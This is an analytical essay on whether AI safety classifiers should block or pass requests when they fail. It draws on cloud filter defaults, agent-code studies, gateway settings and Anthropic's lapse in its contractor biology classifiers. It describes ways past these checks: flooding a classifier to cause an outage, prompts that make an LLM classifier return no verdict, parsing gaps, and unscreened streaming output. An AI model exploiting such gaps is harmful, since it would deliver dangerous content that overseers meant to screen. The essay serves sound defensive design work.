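| Sexual content | Mentions of anatomy in fiction | Sexual abuse of children |
| Violence | Violent scenes in fiction | Planning a bombing |
| Self-harm | A person describing past self-harm | Instructions for suicide |

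This range weakens the claim that a filter mostly stops rudeness. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, the text filter for models on one type of Azure deployment blocks content of medium severity and above by default. Microsoft's example of a low-severity insult would therefore pass even when the filter is working. An outage also lets through medium- and high-severity content. Some of that is only offensive, such as mockery of old people, but some of it could get someone killed.

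Neither list has a separate category for chemical or biological weapons. Microsoft puts weapons in general under violence, and Google's "dangerous content" includes anything that enables access to harmful goods or activities. The two rules are good evidence of how large cloud companies handle general-purpose filters, but little evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI does when a specialized classifier for biological weapons stops responding.

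### Losing the filter without knowing it

The main objection to these defaults is that users don't know when the answers they are reading are unscreened. Azure sends its error message to the developer's program, and users see it only if the developer chooses to show it. The application is protected only if its developer knew to look for the error and wrote code to handle it. That is a lot to expect, since Weng and colleagues found that open-source agent programs seldom enforce everything a task requires.

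Even a developer who checks for a filter error may check the wrong field. Microsoft's documentation called the field content_filter_result in November 2025 and content_filter_results, with an "s", in April 2026. henry_coding101 (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, described trying to block a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting that the standard filter had missed. The block worked on prompts, but the filter on the model's answers returned an error every time. In the posted response, the singular field held the error and the plural field was empty, so a program that checked only the plural field would have missed the error.

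The posted answer was harmless because the model interpreted the term as clapping. Nobody in the discussion established the cause, and a fault with this customer's block list seems as likely as an outage. Either way, the application received unfiltered answers marked as complete.

Google's customers may have even less information. They have to turn on Cloud Logging, a separate service, to see Model Armor's screening results, and Google's guide to the integration doesn't mention an error in the response like Azure's. Google Cloud says that some of the servers that connect AI agents to its other services skip Model Armor when it isn't available in the same jurisdiction, without writing an error or a log entry. This happens because of gaps in regional coverage, not outages, and nearly all the services on Google's list always call Model Armor when it is enabled.

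Defenders of failing open can reply that a visible error lets the developer decide whether to use an unfiltered answer. A children's homework app can discard any answer that includes Azure's error object and ask the child to try again later, so the app fails closed even though Azure failed open. An app that summarizes warehouse inventories can ignore the error and use the answer. If Azure refused every request during a filter outage, neither developer would have an answer to use or discard. Some third-party gateways offer the choice between failing open and failing closed as a setting.

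This is a good reply, but it requires a reliable signal of whether the filter ran, which Azure provides imperfectly and Google's integration may not provide at all. Streaming makes the signal harder to act on, because the app may have to hold back text until the signal arrives.

The reply also depends on the developer wanting to prevent the harm. Developers usually do want to prevent offensive answers, since a company doesn't want its product to insult its customers. But someone seeking help with a weapon can open a developer account and send requests directly, and that person will not discard an unfiltered answer.

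## The case for failing closed

When a service fails open, whoever receives an unscreened answer has to notice and decide what to do. People who favor failing closed want the service to hold the answer back until it passes a check. Their argument goes back to 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for protecting information in computers. One of these, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, reprints the principles and notes that a 2012 revision renamed this one "Deny by default".

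Under this principle, nobody can open a file unless a rule gives them access. Applied to a safety classifier, it means the system sends an answer only if the classifier has passed it. The alternative is to send every answer the classifier hasn't flagged. The two rules give the same results while the classifier is working, because it either passes or flags each answer. When it returns no verdict, the first rule withholds the answer and the second sends it.

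Programmers can easily write a filter that allows everything it doesn't explicitly reject when they mean to write one that allows only what it explicitly approves. STORM, an open-source program that researches a topic and writes an article about it, asks a language model whether the user's topic is appropriate and tells it to reply "Yes." or "No." with a reason. According to Weng and colleagues, STORM rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". If the model writes "no" in lower case, or declines to answer, STORM approves the topic. Checking for "Yes" instead would reject the topic in both cases.

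Another of the 1975 principles, "complete mediation", requires a check on every access, including during startup, recovery and maintenance, when a classifier is especially likely to be missing. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permissions might have changed since. A chat service that reused old verdicts during an outage would run a similar risk, since a harmless sentence can become part of a harmful request later in a conversation.

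### Harm that nobody can undo

Most refusals only delay the user, because the same question will go through once the classifier is back. Some harmful answers do permanent damage, so *PolicyGuard*, the data-leak filter for AI coding assistants, blocks a prompt whenever its classifier returns no usable result.

The argument is stronger for agents. A person can ignore a bad suggestion, but an agent may act on the model's output, for example by deleting files, before anyone has read it. Weng and colleagues traced 917 kinds of model output through 40 agent programs and found that 48% could determine what the program did next or run as code. Of those, 73% went only to the program or to other models.

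*PolicyGuard* also shows that the number of harmless prompts blocked by failing closed depends heavily on ordinary engineering. In a test on 927 prompts, the filter stopped 96.5% of those containing sensitive material and wrongly blocked 17 of the 559 harmless ones, or 3.0%. But about 10% of the classifier's replies were not in the required format. If the software had blocked every prompt that got a malformed reply, it would have turned away about 56 harmless prompts for bad formatting alone, assuming the malformed replies were spread evenly. That is about three times as many as the classifier wrongly blocked. Instead, the software used a second method to extract the decision from the malformed replies. Two of the other models tested as classifiers always used the right format, though both caught less of the sensitive material.

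The time limit matters in the same way. Half of the verdicts arrived within 0.67 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds, so the filter's ten-second limit is ample. A team that cut the limit to 2.4 seconds to shorten programmers' waits would block about one prompt in 20 on an ordinary day.

### Attackers who cause the missing verdict

An attacker may be able to cause a filter outage, for example by flooding the classifier with traffic. If the service fails open, the attacker can then ask for anything the main model will still answer. Failing closed keeps the attacker from getting forbidden answers this way, though it still lets them stop the service.

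An attacker may not need an outage to get past a filter that fails open. Many classifiers are themselves language models, and a prompt can contain instructions aimed at them. Of the 2,000 prompts written to develop and test *PolicyGuard*, 272 tried to manipulate the classifier. Suppose one such prompt causes a classifier to write a poem instead of a verdict. A service that fails open lets the prompt through because its software can't find a verdict, even though the classifier is working normally on other requests. A service that fails closed blocks that one request, which came from someone trying to get around the check.

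Requests that cause the classifier to return an unreadable verdict are more likely to be harmful than ordinary traffic, so failing closed on them is justified at a lower level of harm. A network fault gives no information about whether the request it interrupts is harmful. A provider could reasonably fail open for network faults and still refuse requests when the classifier's verdict is unreadable.

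### Failures that people notice

Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for the principle was that people notice a faulty check sooner when it refuses access than when it grants it. Someone who is refused complains and an engineer fixes the check, whereas a fault that grants access may go unnoticed because everything appears to work.

Skyvern, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, had a fault that let forbidden clicks through. When Weng and colleagues tested it, its policy engine denied a forbidden click in every run, but the code that performed the clicks never read the decision. If the fault had blocked every click instead, users would have noticed on the first day.

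The trade described earlier, in which failing open replaces each minute of downtime with about one minute of unscreened service, assumes that the outage lasts equally long under either default. Suppose engineers need 43 minutes to repair a classifier when its failure is blocking every user. If the same failure let requests through until someone checked the logs, and the team checked them once a week, it would last three and a half days on average, more than 100 times as long.

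Failing closed makes a filter outage hard to miss, because users will report a service that refuses every request. Advocates of failing open can reply that an alarm on missing verdicts would reveal the outage under either default. That is true for a well-run provider, which should have such an alarm anyway, but the alarm can also break without anyone noticing.

### Errors that turn into approvals

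Weng and colleagues provide the best evidence of how often software fails open. The 40 programs they studied contain 13.4 million lines of code, and each has more than 5,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. They include coding assistants, research tools and agents for finance and security testing. The programs call language models for many purposes, and safety checks are only a small part of that use.

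A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so the researchers needed an independent account of what each program should have checked. They divided the work among four AI agents:

1. The first read the code and described what the call was for, without saying how the program handled it.
2. The second saw only that description and worked out which requirements the program should enforce.
3. The third saw only the code and listed the requirements it did enforce.
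4. The fourth compared the two lists.

Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgments in all.

The second agent's lists contained 2,699 requirements, and the programs failed to fully meet 1,697 of them (63%). In 130 cases the verdict was "conflicting", meaning that the program allowed what the requirement ruled out. Of these, 57 (44%) involved fail-open handling, in which the program responds to a bad reply or a failed call by continuing with a default or treating it as a normal result. Fail-open handling accounted for only 146 (9%) of all the unmet requirements, but those were spread across 30 of the 40 programs.

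Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The model can allow the action, deny it or refer it to the user. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request to the model fails, the check returns "allow".

Two later guards in the same program fail closed, stopping the action if a safety check reports an error. But the earlier code has already replaced the error with an ordinary approval, so the guards never receive it. A program with three layers of protection can therefore fail open because of a few lines in the first. To prevent this, the first layer has to pass on the error so that the later guards can distinguish a missing verdict from an approval.

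The study gives less support to the claim that fail-open handling often leads to serious harm. The researchers also looked for gaps that an attacker could exploit or a model's mistake could trigger. Only 23 of the 146 fail-open gaps affected an output with a complete path to harm. Fixing the fail-open handling would have narrowed that path in one case and closed it in none, because the damage came from another missing check. The researchers excluded gaps that appear only when someone changes the default settings, so they probably left out Gemini CLI's optional check.

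### Chosen and accidental defaults

A default is deliberate if someone considered what should happen when the check fails and wrote the program to do it. It is accidental if it results from error-handling code written for another purpose, usually to keep the program from crashing. Microsoft deliberately lets requests through when its filter fails, and documents the rule, while *PolicyGuard* deliberately blocks them.

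STORM's default looks accidental, because it is hard to think of a reason for wanting both of its behaviors. It fails closed when the call to the model fails outright, telling the user that the topic is inappropriate, but fails open when the model replies in an unexpected form, approving the topic. In Gemini CLI, someone may have deliberately written "allow" as the response to an error, but whoever wrote the later guards evidently expected errors to stop the action.

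Accidents of this kind are likely because programmers put most of their effort into keeping programs running. Weng and colleagues counted 479 rules for handling errors and retrying after a model call, but only 114 that checked whether a value was in an allowed set or range. Security specialists have begun to treat the problem as a separate category. Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025* reports that OWASP added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to the 2025 version of its widely used list of web application security risks, and that the new entry includes failing open. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* now lists it in a public catalog of software weaknesses.

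Most arguments for failing open assume that someone has weighed the likely harm against the remaining safeguards, so they don't apply to accidental defaults. Documentation may not reveal the default, because it describes what the developers intended. One coding agent in the study, Codewhale, runs Python code from a model's replies without a sandbox (an isolated environment), although its documentation calls the feature "sandboxed". A more reliable way to find the default is to switch off the classifier in a test system and send a request, then repeat the test with a slow classifier and with one that returns nonsense.

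Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is most persuasive as protection against accidents. They argued that a system built on permission tends to refuse when its design or implementation contains a mistake. A provider can accept this and still fail open in some situations, as long as it codes each one as an explicit exception. Any unforeseen failure would then lead to a refusal.

### Lost service and bypassed gates

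The most obvious objection to failing closed is the lost service. Schwarz (2025) warns in *Countermind*, a proposed security design for language models, that blocking too many harmless requests may make an application unusable. During an outage, a service that fails closed blocks all of them. Retries, a sensible time limit and better parsing can reduce the number of missing verdicts, but they do little in an outage that lasts for hours. For low-severity toxicity, the objection is hard to answer, since refusing everyone does far more harm than a few insults. The case for failing closed is much stronger for weapons classifiers.

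People may also find ways around a check that keeps interrupting them. Lampson argues in *Computer Security in the Real World* that because security is a nuisance to run, people learn from experience how little of it they can get away with. At the false-positive rate in the *PolicyGuard* test, a programmer who sends 50 harmless prompts a day would get one or two wrongful refusals even without an outage. If outages add many more, the programmer may switch to a personal account that has no filter. Failing closed would then leave the company with less screening than failing open, because the personal account stays unfiltered after the outage ends.

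The provider's own engineers face a similar temptation. Late in a long outage, someone may disable the classifier to get the service running again and then forget to turn it back on.

One reply is to make the check impossible to bypass. *AuthGuard-R*, the design for checking a language model's commands to a robot, recommends making the check a mandatory step between the model and the motors, and warns against letting the robot carry out the model's raw command when the checking software crashes. This works for a robot, but it is harder to enforce in a company, which has less control over which websites its programmers visit.

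Another reply is to provide an official way to override the check. *AuthGuard-R* ties supervisors' approval of high-risk actions to a particular task and action, and suggests that such approvals should expire quickly. An AI provider could likewise require a named person to approve any override during an outage, limited to one product and one hour. The service would still be answering unscreened, but someone would have chosen to allow that, and the check would apply again automatically when the hour ended.

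### When a refusal is not safe

Massacci objects to the principle itself because it relies on an unstated assumption that refusing a request does no harm. In 1975, people used computers mainly to store and look up information, so a user whose request was refused still had everything they had before. Software now controls heaters, cars and aircraft, where a refusal can leave someone unable to stop something dangerous.

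In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut off a heating system's internet connection. The heaters kept restarting to try to reconnect until the heating shut down. Residents had a freezing week before the system was disconnected by hand and put behind a firewall. Massacci also cites the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to take control back from the anti-stall software. Seconds later, the software put the aircraft into a dive because of faulty sensor readings.

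Failing closed usually does little harm when a chatbot only answers questions, because a refusal leaves most users where they were, apart from the few who urgently need an answer. The risk is greater when an agent is halfway through a task. If it has moved half of a company's records to a new database when its classifier goes down, stopping there may do more damage than finishing.

*AuthGuard-R* deals with this by defining emergency actions that are allowed only under narrow conditions, which are difficult to write. In one early trial, the robot's instructions allowed it to return to base but left out the intended condition that its battery be low, so the check approved an unwarranted return. The paper also describes attackers who fake an emergency to keep a robot idle, so even permission to stop can be abused.

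A chatbot's prewritten emergency advice is safe to show to anyone during an outage. The equivalent for an agent would be permission to undo its last step, save its work and alert a person. A broader exception, such as answering medical questions, would require a way to identify which questions were medical. The classifier couldn't do this because it would be down, and if the system relied on the user's word, an attacker could claim to be ill.

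## The case for different defaults by severity, and for letting customers choose

A provider that runs several classifiers can give each one its own outage default. Under the tiered position, the service stops answering when the classifier for weapons or child sexual abuse material is down, but keeps answering when the one for mild toxicity or writing quality is down. In the cost comparison, which used invented inputs, failing closed on toxicity cost 250 times as much as failing open, while the two defaults cost the same for catastrophic misuse. Anyone who thinks a weapons answer does somewhat more harm than the comparison assumed, or who gives extra weight to irreversible losses, would fail closed on weapons and still fail open on toxicity.

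*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026), a design for governing AI agents, proposes setting the default by risk. If the safety check times out, high-risk actions fail closed, while lower-risk actions may fail open, provided the system logs them and escalates them for review.

tianpan.co's *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* (2026) draws the line at a much lower level of harm than mass casualties. It would let a filter that removes obvious personal data fail open, with a log entry and a later retry, because a few missed redactions in ten minutes are annoying but recoverable. A jailbreak check on a program that can issue refunds or send emails should fail closed, because one miss could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The post recommends sorting checks by the worst loss they guard against, so two checks on the same product feature may need different defaults.

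### Self-harm

Self-harm is hard to place in either tier. Instructions for suicide can do irreversible damage, which is a reason to fail closed. But the person asking is often the one the classifier is meant to protect, and an error message can also hurt someone in crisis.

Refusing requests about weapons mostly hurts people who had nothing to do with the danger, but with self-harm, either default can hurt the same people. Suppose that 1,000 people in crisis write to a chatbot during an outage, and that the model's own training handles 990 of the conversations well. Failing open gives ten people a harmful answer, while failing closed gives all 1,000 an error. If the error does as much damage to one person in 100 as a harmful answer would, the two defaults are equally bad. These numbers are invented, and the rate of harm from errors would be hard to measure, because someone who gives up after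 an error message leaves little trace in the provider's records.

Adding crisis-line numbers to the error message would make a refusal less harmful. The chatbot would have to show them to everyone it refused, even someone asking for a recipe, because it couldn't tell who was in crisis.

The right default also depends on the product. According to tianpan.co, failing open is defensible for a coding assistant but dangerous for a healthcare service or a product that children use. In an example from Malomgré and Simoens, a hospital assistant drafts replies to patients, and when its safety check is too uncertain about a draft, the assistant declines to answer or passes the case to a clinician. A companion app may have no one available to take over a conversation at three in the morning.

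### Not knowing how severe a request is

Tiered defaults have a serious practical problem. The service uses the classifier to determine whether a request concerns a nerve agent or a rude poem, so it can't assign the request to a tier when the classifier is down.

*SAGE* (2026) proposes a safety system for generative AI that grades its response to each request. The system estimates the probability that the request falls into each of six risk domains, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and harassment. It also scores the request's severity, how usable the answer would be, and how uncertain the assessment is. It uses these scores to pick one of five responses, ranging from a normal answer to starting a previously authorized incident process. If the check went down, the system would have none of the scores it needs to choose among these responses.

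Some products couldn't apply different defaults to different harms even if the customer wanted them to. The content moderation check described in TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* uses a single OpenAI service to screen for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. An outage of that service removes all four protections at once, so a customer could not fail open on hate and closed on violence.

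A tiered rule therefore has to use information that is still available during the outage.

### Which check failed

Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each detecting a specific type of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*. A provider with this setup can choose a fail-open or fail-closed default for each classifier, so it doesn't have to judge each request.

Failing closed only for the most serious harms reduces how often the service stops. Suppose a service has ten classifiers, and that the service and each classifier are independently available 99.9% of the time. If the service fails closed on all ten, it is down for about 473 minutes a month. If it fails closed on only the two most serious, it is down for about 130 minutes. The service still has to refuse every request when either of those two classifiers is down, because without the weapons classifier, for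 example, it can't identify which requests are about weapons.

Checks for child sexual abuse material can be narrower. Anthropic compares a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each image uploaded to its own products with databases of known abuse images. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such material. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, or 84%, and a classifier that looks for previously unknown material produced 2,018.

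If only the classifier fails, hash matching, which produces most of the reports, can keep working. If hash matching fails, the provider can refuse image uploads and continue to answer text. Neither measure helps with a written request for sexual content about a child, which has no image to match. The reports cover only what the checks found, so they don't show how much material got past both.

### Which model is answering

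The provider also knows which model a request is for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes real-time classifiers and other enhanced protections against chemical and biological weapons for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4, which was noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry, had only lighter protections, such as training to avoid harmful answers.

A provider that offers a model without a weapons classifier has already decided to accept unscreened answers from it. When the classifier goes down, the provider could therefore fail closed only on models it would not have released without one, and customers using its other models would notice nothing. But this rule would stop the most capable models, which are often the ones customers most want, and it will apply to a larger share of the provider's models as they improve.

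Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. A provider could do the same when the classifier returns no result. This would be one of several reduced services between a full answer and a refusal.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with that classifier blocking almost all biology queries, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse for weapons could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic accepted many false positives for several weeks to release the model sooner. A provider with those priorities would presumably also accept a few hours of refusals during an outage, at least for biology.

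### Who is asking

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which organizations with a legitimate need can be exempted from certain classifier actions. Anthropic first verifies that the organization is genuine, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's usage policy. It continues to monitor exempt accounts and can turn the classifiers back on if it sees misuse.

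An account exempt from a classifier loses no protection when that classifier fails, so the provider can keep serving it. Anthropic also varies classifier coverage between products. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Fable 5 and the invitation-only Mythos 5 have the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) but different classifiers.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards for biological AI models, ranks access control as the most consequential layer because it determines whether a developer can enforce the later ones. But the checks have to match the danger. A bank that has paid its bills for ten years is a reliable customer, but its payment record doesn't establish whether it has a legitimate reason to want help with virology.

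Attackers may also get hold of an approved account. Anthropic pays outside companies to watch for leaked access keys, particularly those of exempt organizations. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how a few contractors used an exploit to get a key to Mythos Preview that let them hold unrestricted conversations. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. Traffic can also be mislabeled, as when an "internal use" flag kept Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers off contractors' conversations for eleven months.

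### What the request would do

With agents, the provider can often judge the stakes from the action. A request to delete a database names the tool that would delete it, and ordinary software can read that name without a classifier. The provider could let an agent go on reading files during an outage but stop it from sending money. TrueFoundry's gateway could apply such a rule when it checks each tool call, before the tool runs.

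A tool's name doesn't always show whether an action is harmful. An agent with permission to send emails could send a meeting invitation or a stolen customer list, and a general tool for running code could do almost anything. In a chat, the only action is writing an answer, whether the user asks for a joke or for instructions to build a weapon, so the rule works much better for theft and sabotage by agents than for dangerous information.

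### Holding only suspicious requests

A first check that takes little compute can further reduce refusals if it keeps working when the main check fails. In the cascade from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first stage is a linear probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the main model produces internally as it writes. The second is a separate classifier built on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When an exchange scores above the probe's threshold, the system escalates it to the classifier and combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

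If only the second stage fails, the service can hold the exchanges that the probe escalates and answer the rest, which would have gone through even with both stages working. Failing closed would then hold up only part of the traffic instead of all of it. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5%.

This table applies those shares to the invented inputs from the cost comparison. It assumes that the first stage escalates nearly every harmful request and that a similar cascade exists for toxicity.

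| Share of requests refused | Cost per request of failing closed | Break-even harm, catastrophic misuse | Break-even harm, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0.05 | $1 million | $250 |
| 5.5% | $0.00275 | $55,000 | $13.75 |
| 1% | $0.0005 | $10,000 | $2.50 |

In the comparison, the expected harm of a delivered answer was $1 million for weapons and $1 for toxicity. With the cascade at 5.5%, failing closed is about 18 times cheaper for weapons. Failing open is still almost 14 times cheaper for toxicity, and it remains the better choice even with the cascade at 1%. A cascade considerably strengthens the case for tiers. Justifying failing closed for weapons no longer requires a precise estimate of the harm, because failing closed would be cheaper even if the estimate were nearly 18 times too high.

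Users would still notice the refusals. At the ChatGPT traffic used earlier, a 43-minute outage of the second stage would hold about 4 million messages instead of 75 million. Nearly all of those 4 million would be harmless. In the trial, the system refused 0.05% of queries with both stages working, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges would normally end in a refusal.

Scientists would probably face more than their share of refusals, since the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If a refusal costs each of these users 50 cents instead of five, the break-even harm at 5.5% rises to $550,000, which is still below $1 million but by a much smaller margin.

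The provider may not have to refuse every escalated request, because the probe produces its own score. In tests on recorded jailbreak attempts, a probe did almost as well as the Haiku-based classifier when both were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. During an outage, the service could raise the probe's threshold and use it alone, refusing perhaps one chat in 1,000 instead of one in 18. But those attempts were old, and an attacker who knew the second stage was down could look for prompts that get past the probe.

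The probe also uses numbers that the main model has already computed, so an overloaded classifier server would not necessarily affect it. If the probe fails, the service has no way to select which exchanges to hold, and it must again answer or refuse everyone unless the second stage has enough capacity to screen all the traffic.

Cheaper and more accurate screening makes this design easier to adopt. Anthropic's original 2025 classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, more than seven times the new system's rate. The previous generation of classifiers had already cut refusals to 0.073%, so the new system's main gain over it was in cost, since it needed 3.5% as much computing.

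OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage is a fast topic classifier that checks whether content concerns biology. If the slower stage failed, OpenAI could refuse questions about biology and answer everything else. That would be easy to explain to users, but it would block students revising for an exam as well as people planning an attack.

### What the laboratories commit to

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 standard requires safeguards that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its seven criteria are threat modeling, defense in depth, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards), rapid remediation, monitoring, trusted users and third-party environments. None is specifically about a classifier that stops responding.

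Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets the standard as requiring the company to identify the most likely paths to a weapon and put significant obstacles in them, not to build safeguards that work every time. The report also says that nobody can yet confidently quantify the expected damage, so a break-even calculation would not settle the matter for Anthropic.

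The standard could support either default. Someone making persistent attempts can wait for an outage, which favors failing closed. But Anthropic expects dangerous users without expertise to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and a provider could cite this to justify failing open for a few minutes. Anthropic acknowledges it may be wrong about the time needed, and Mowshowitz argues that one conversation could be enough for an attacker who is stuck on only a step or two.

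Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about Fable 5 explains what happens when the biology classifier flags a request, but not when it returns no verdict. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also link safeguards to dangerous capabilities. A commitment to run a classifier does not set an outage default, so a company could nominally keep that commitment while its software failed open. To be useful to an outsider, the commitment would have to state the default, the models it covers and who can override it.

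### Settings that customers control

Many companies reach AI models through a gateway, software that sits between their application and the models and runs safety checks on the traffic. Gateways often let the customer choose what happens when a check stops working. The reasoning is that the customer knows its users and how much an interruption would hurt its business.

TrueFoundry offers three modes for each check:

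| Mode | If the check finds a violation | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Block | Block |
| Enforce But Ignore On Error | Block | Let through |
| Audit | Let through and log | Let through |

TrueFoundry advises customers to start with Audit, to see what the check would have blocked, and then move to Enforce But Ignore On Error. It recommends Enforce for customers that need strict compliance. Under this advice, a customer's checks will fail open unless the customer needs strict compliance.

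Even in Enforce, its strictest mode, TrueFoundry does not check a model's output when the application streams the answer, because those checks need the complete text. A customer who streams answers could therefore send all of them unscreened, even without an outage.

LiteLLM, another gateway, has the opposite default. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* explains how to connect Google's filter to any model the gateway serves. The fail_on_error setting is true unless the customer changes it, so the gateway blocks a request when Model Armor returns an error. Google's own connection between Model Armor and Gemini lets such requests through, so the same filter can fail open or closed depending on how the customer connects to it.

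LiteLLM's default can block requests even when Model Armor is working. The gateway rejects documents larger than 4 MB, which Model Armor cannot scan, and attachments that are only links, because there is nothing to scan. A customer could avoid this by setting fail_on_error to false, but would then lose protection during outages as well. LiteLLM also offers a narrower setting that lets links through but still blocks requests when Model Armor fails, which removes one reason to turn off the whole safeguard.

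Cisco's DefenseClaw, a security product for AI agents, fails open by default. Cisco argues that disabling a developer's tools every time the checking service restarts is worse than a brief gap in inspection. A strict-availability option blocks the agent when the service is unreachable, and a separate setting can block on unusable replies. Cisco recommends using both blocks only for regulated systems that serve several organizations and cannot miss an inspection, and warns that someone must then be on call for every failure. For developers' laptops, it recommends leaving both settings open.

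Fiddler, which sells checks that work with LiteLLM, blocks the request by default if its service can't be reached, but lets the request through if one of its internal checks doesn't finish. A customer who tests this by disconnecting the service would see it fail closed, and might wrongly conclude that it always does.

Vendors disagree about what customers expect. Penserai's *LLM guardrails*, a guide to software that uses a language model to check automated actions, defends a closed default, arguing that people who turn on a safety check assume it has run. Mend's *Error handling* describes a toolkit that lets the request continue and marks the check as failed. Mend calls this mode "fail-safe", the term Saltzer and Schroeder used for refusing access.

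With so many variations, a customer may not get the behavior it thinks it chose. Cisco warns that older DefenseClaw settings, also called fail_mode, may still read "closed" in a customer's configuration, but the scripts that run the checks ignore them. A developer can also override their company's choice for unusable replies by changing a variable on their own machine.

### Whose risk the customer can accept

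Customer choice works best when the customer bears most of the harm. A games company may lose a player and some of its reputation if its chatbot insults that player, and it loses business if the chatbot is unavailable during a tournament. The company can compare these losses better than its AI provider can, and it bears much of the harm if it chooses badly.

The argument for letting customers choose is weaker when their users bear the harm. A school that buys a homework assistant may want it to fail open because teachers complain about interruptions, but the children who see the unfiltered answers had no say. Their parents might accept the occasional rude reply but object strongly to instructions for self-harm. The provider therefore has reason to limit the school's choice, or at least to require the school to tell parents what it has chosen.

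Almost everyone endangered by catastrophic misuse is not a party to the contract. A software company that chooses to fail open on weapons requests gets the full benefit of uninterrupted service but bears only a tiny part of the risk of an epidemic. Even an honest company that calculates carefully would therefore tend to choose failing open too often, and a dishonest one might choose it to get unscreened answers.

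The same applies to child sexual abuse material, because a company can decide how much embarrassment to risk but cannot consent to harm on a child's behalf.

A provider could set a minimum for these categories that customers can make stricter but not looser. Anthropic has made a similar commitment for working classifiers, which it says it keeps consistent when its models run on other companies' clouds. Its newer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let customers choose where they store their logs, who holds the encryption keys and whether review is fully automated. None of these options changes how the model behaves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

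A customer might ask to opt out of the minimum by promising to run its own weapons filter during an outage. Most filters it could download would be a poor replacement. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested open-source safety models on 73 biology problems, and most did no better than chance. Llama Guard 4, the best, scored 58%. The models missed dangerous tasks and also blocked legitimate research.

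Some customers would have good reason to object to a fixed minimum. A vaccine company that poses little danger to anyone might lose a day's work each time the biology classifier failed. Vetting such customers deals with this better than letting them choose a setting. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals more permissive biology safeguards, so the provider can verify the company before an outage and keep serving it when the classifier fails.

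## How much harm passes while a classifier is off

The cost comparison assumed, without evidence, that one request in 10 million seeks help with catastrophic misuse. The best evidence on the actual rate comes from Anthropic, which mistakenly let a large group of people use its models for eleven months without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It later searched their conversations for misuse.

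### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

Anthropic uses outside firms to find people who compare its models' answers, evaluate the models' safety and try to make them misbehave, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These workers access the models through human-feedback platforms, which are separate from the public products.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking biological classifiers had not run on any traffic through these contractor platforms. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released models with those classifiers, to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, while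 the rest only rated a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never saw anything the classifiers would have flagged. This was the kind of silent fault that Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about, and it lasted almost a year.

Outside vendors vetted the workers, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even a "CB-1" threat actor. Anthropic uses CB-1 for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so a CB-1 threat actor is presumably someone with that background. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

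Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the messages people had sent for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A handful of the conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for either research or a weapon.

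Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

### From 62 transcripts to a break-even figure

If we count one harmful exchange per transcript, 62 in 133 million is about 5 in 10 million. This rate covers conversations that a model flagged as suspicious and that had no obvious innocent explanation. Staff then judged that none of them was clear misuse.

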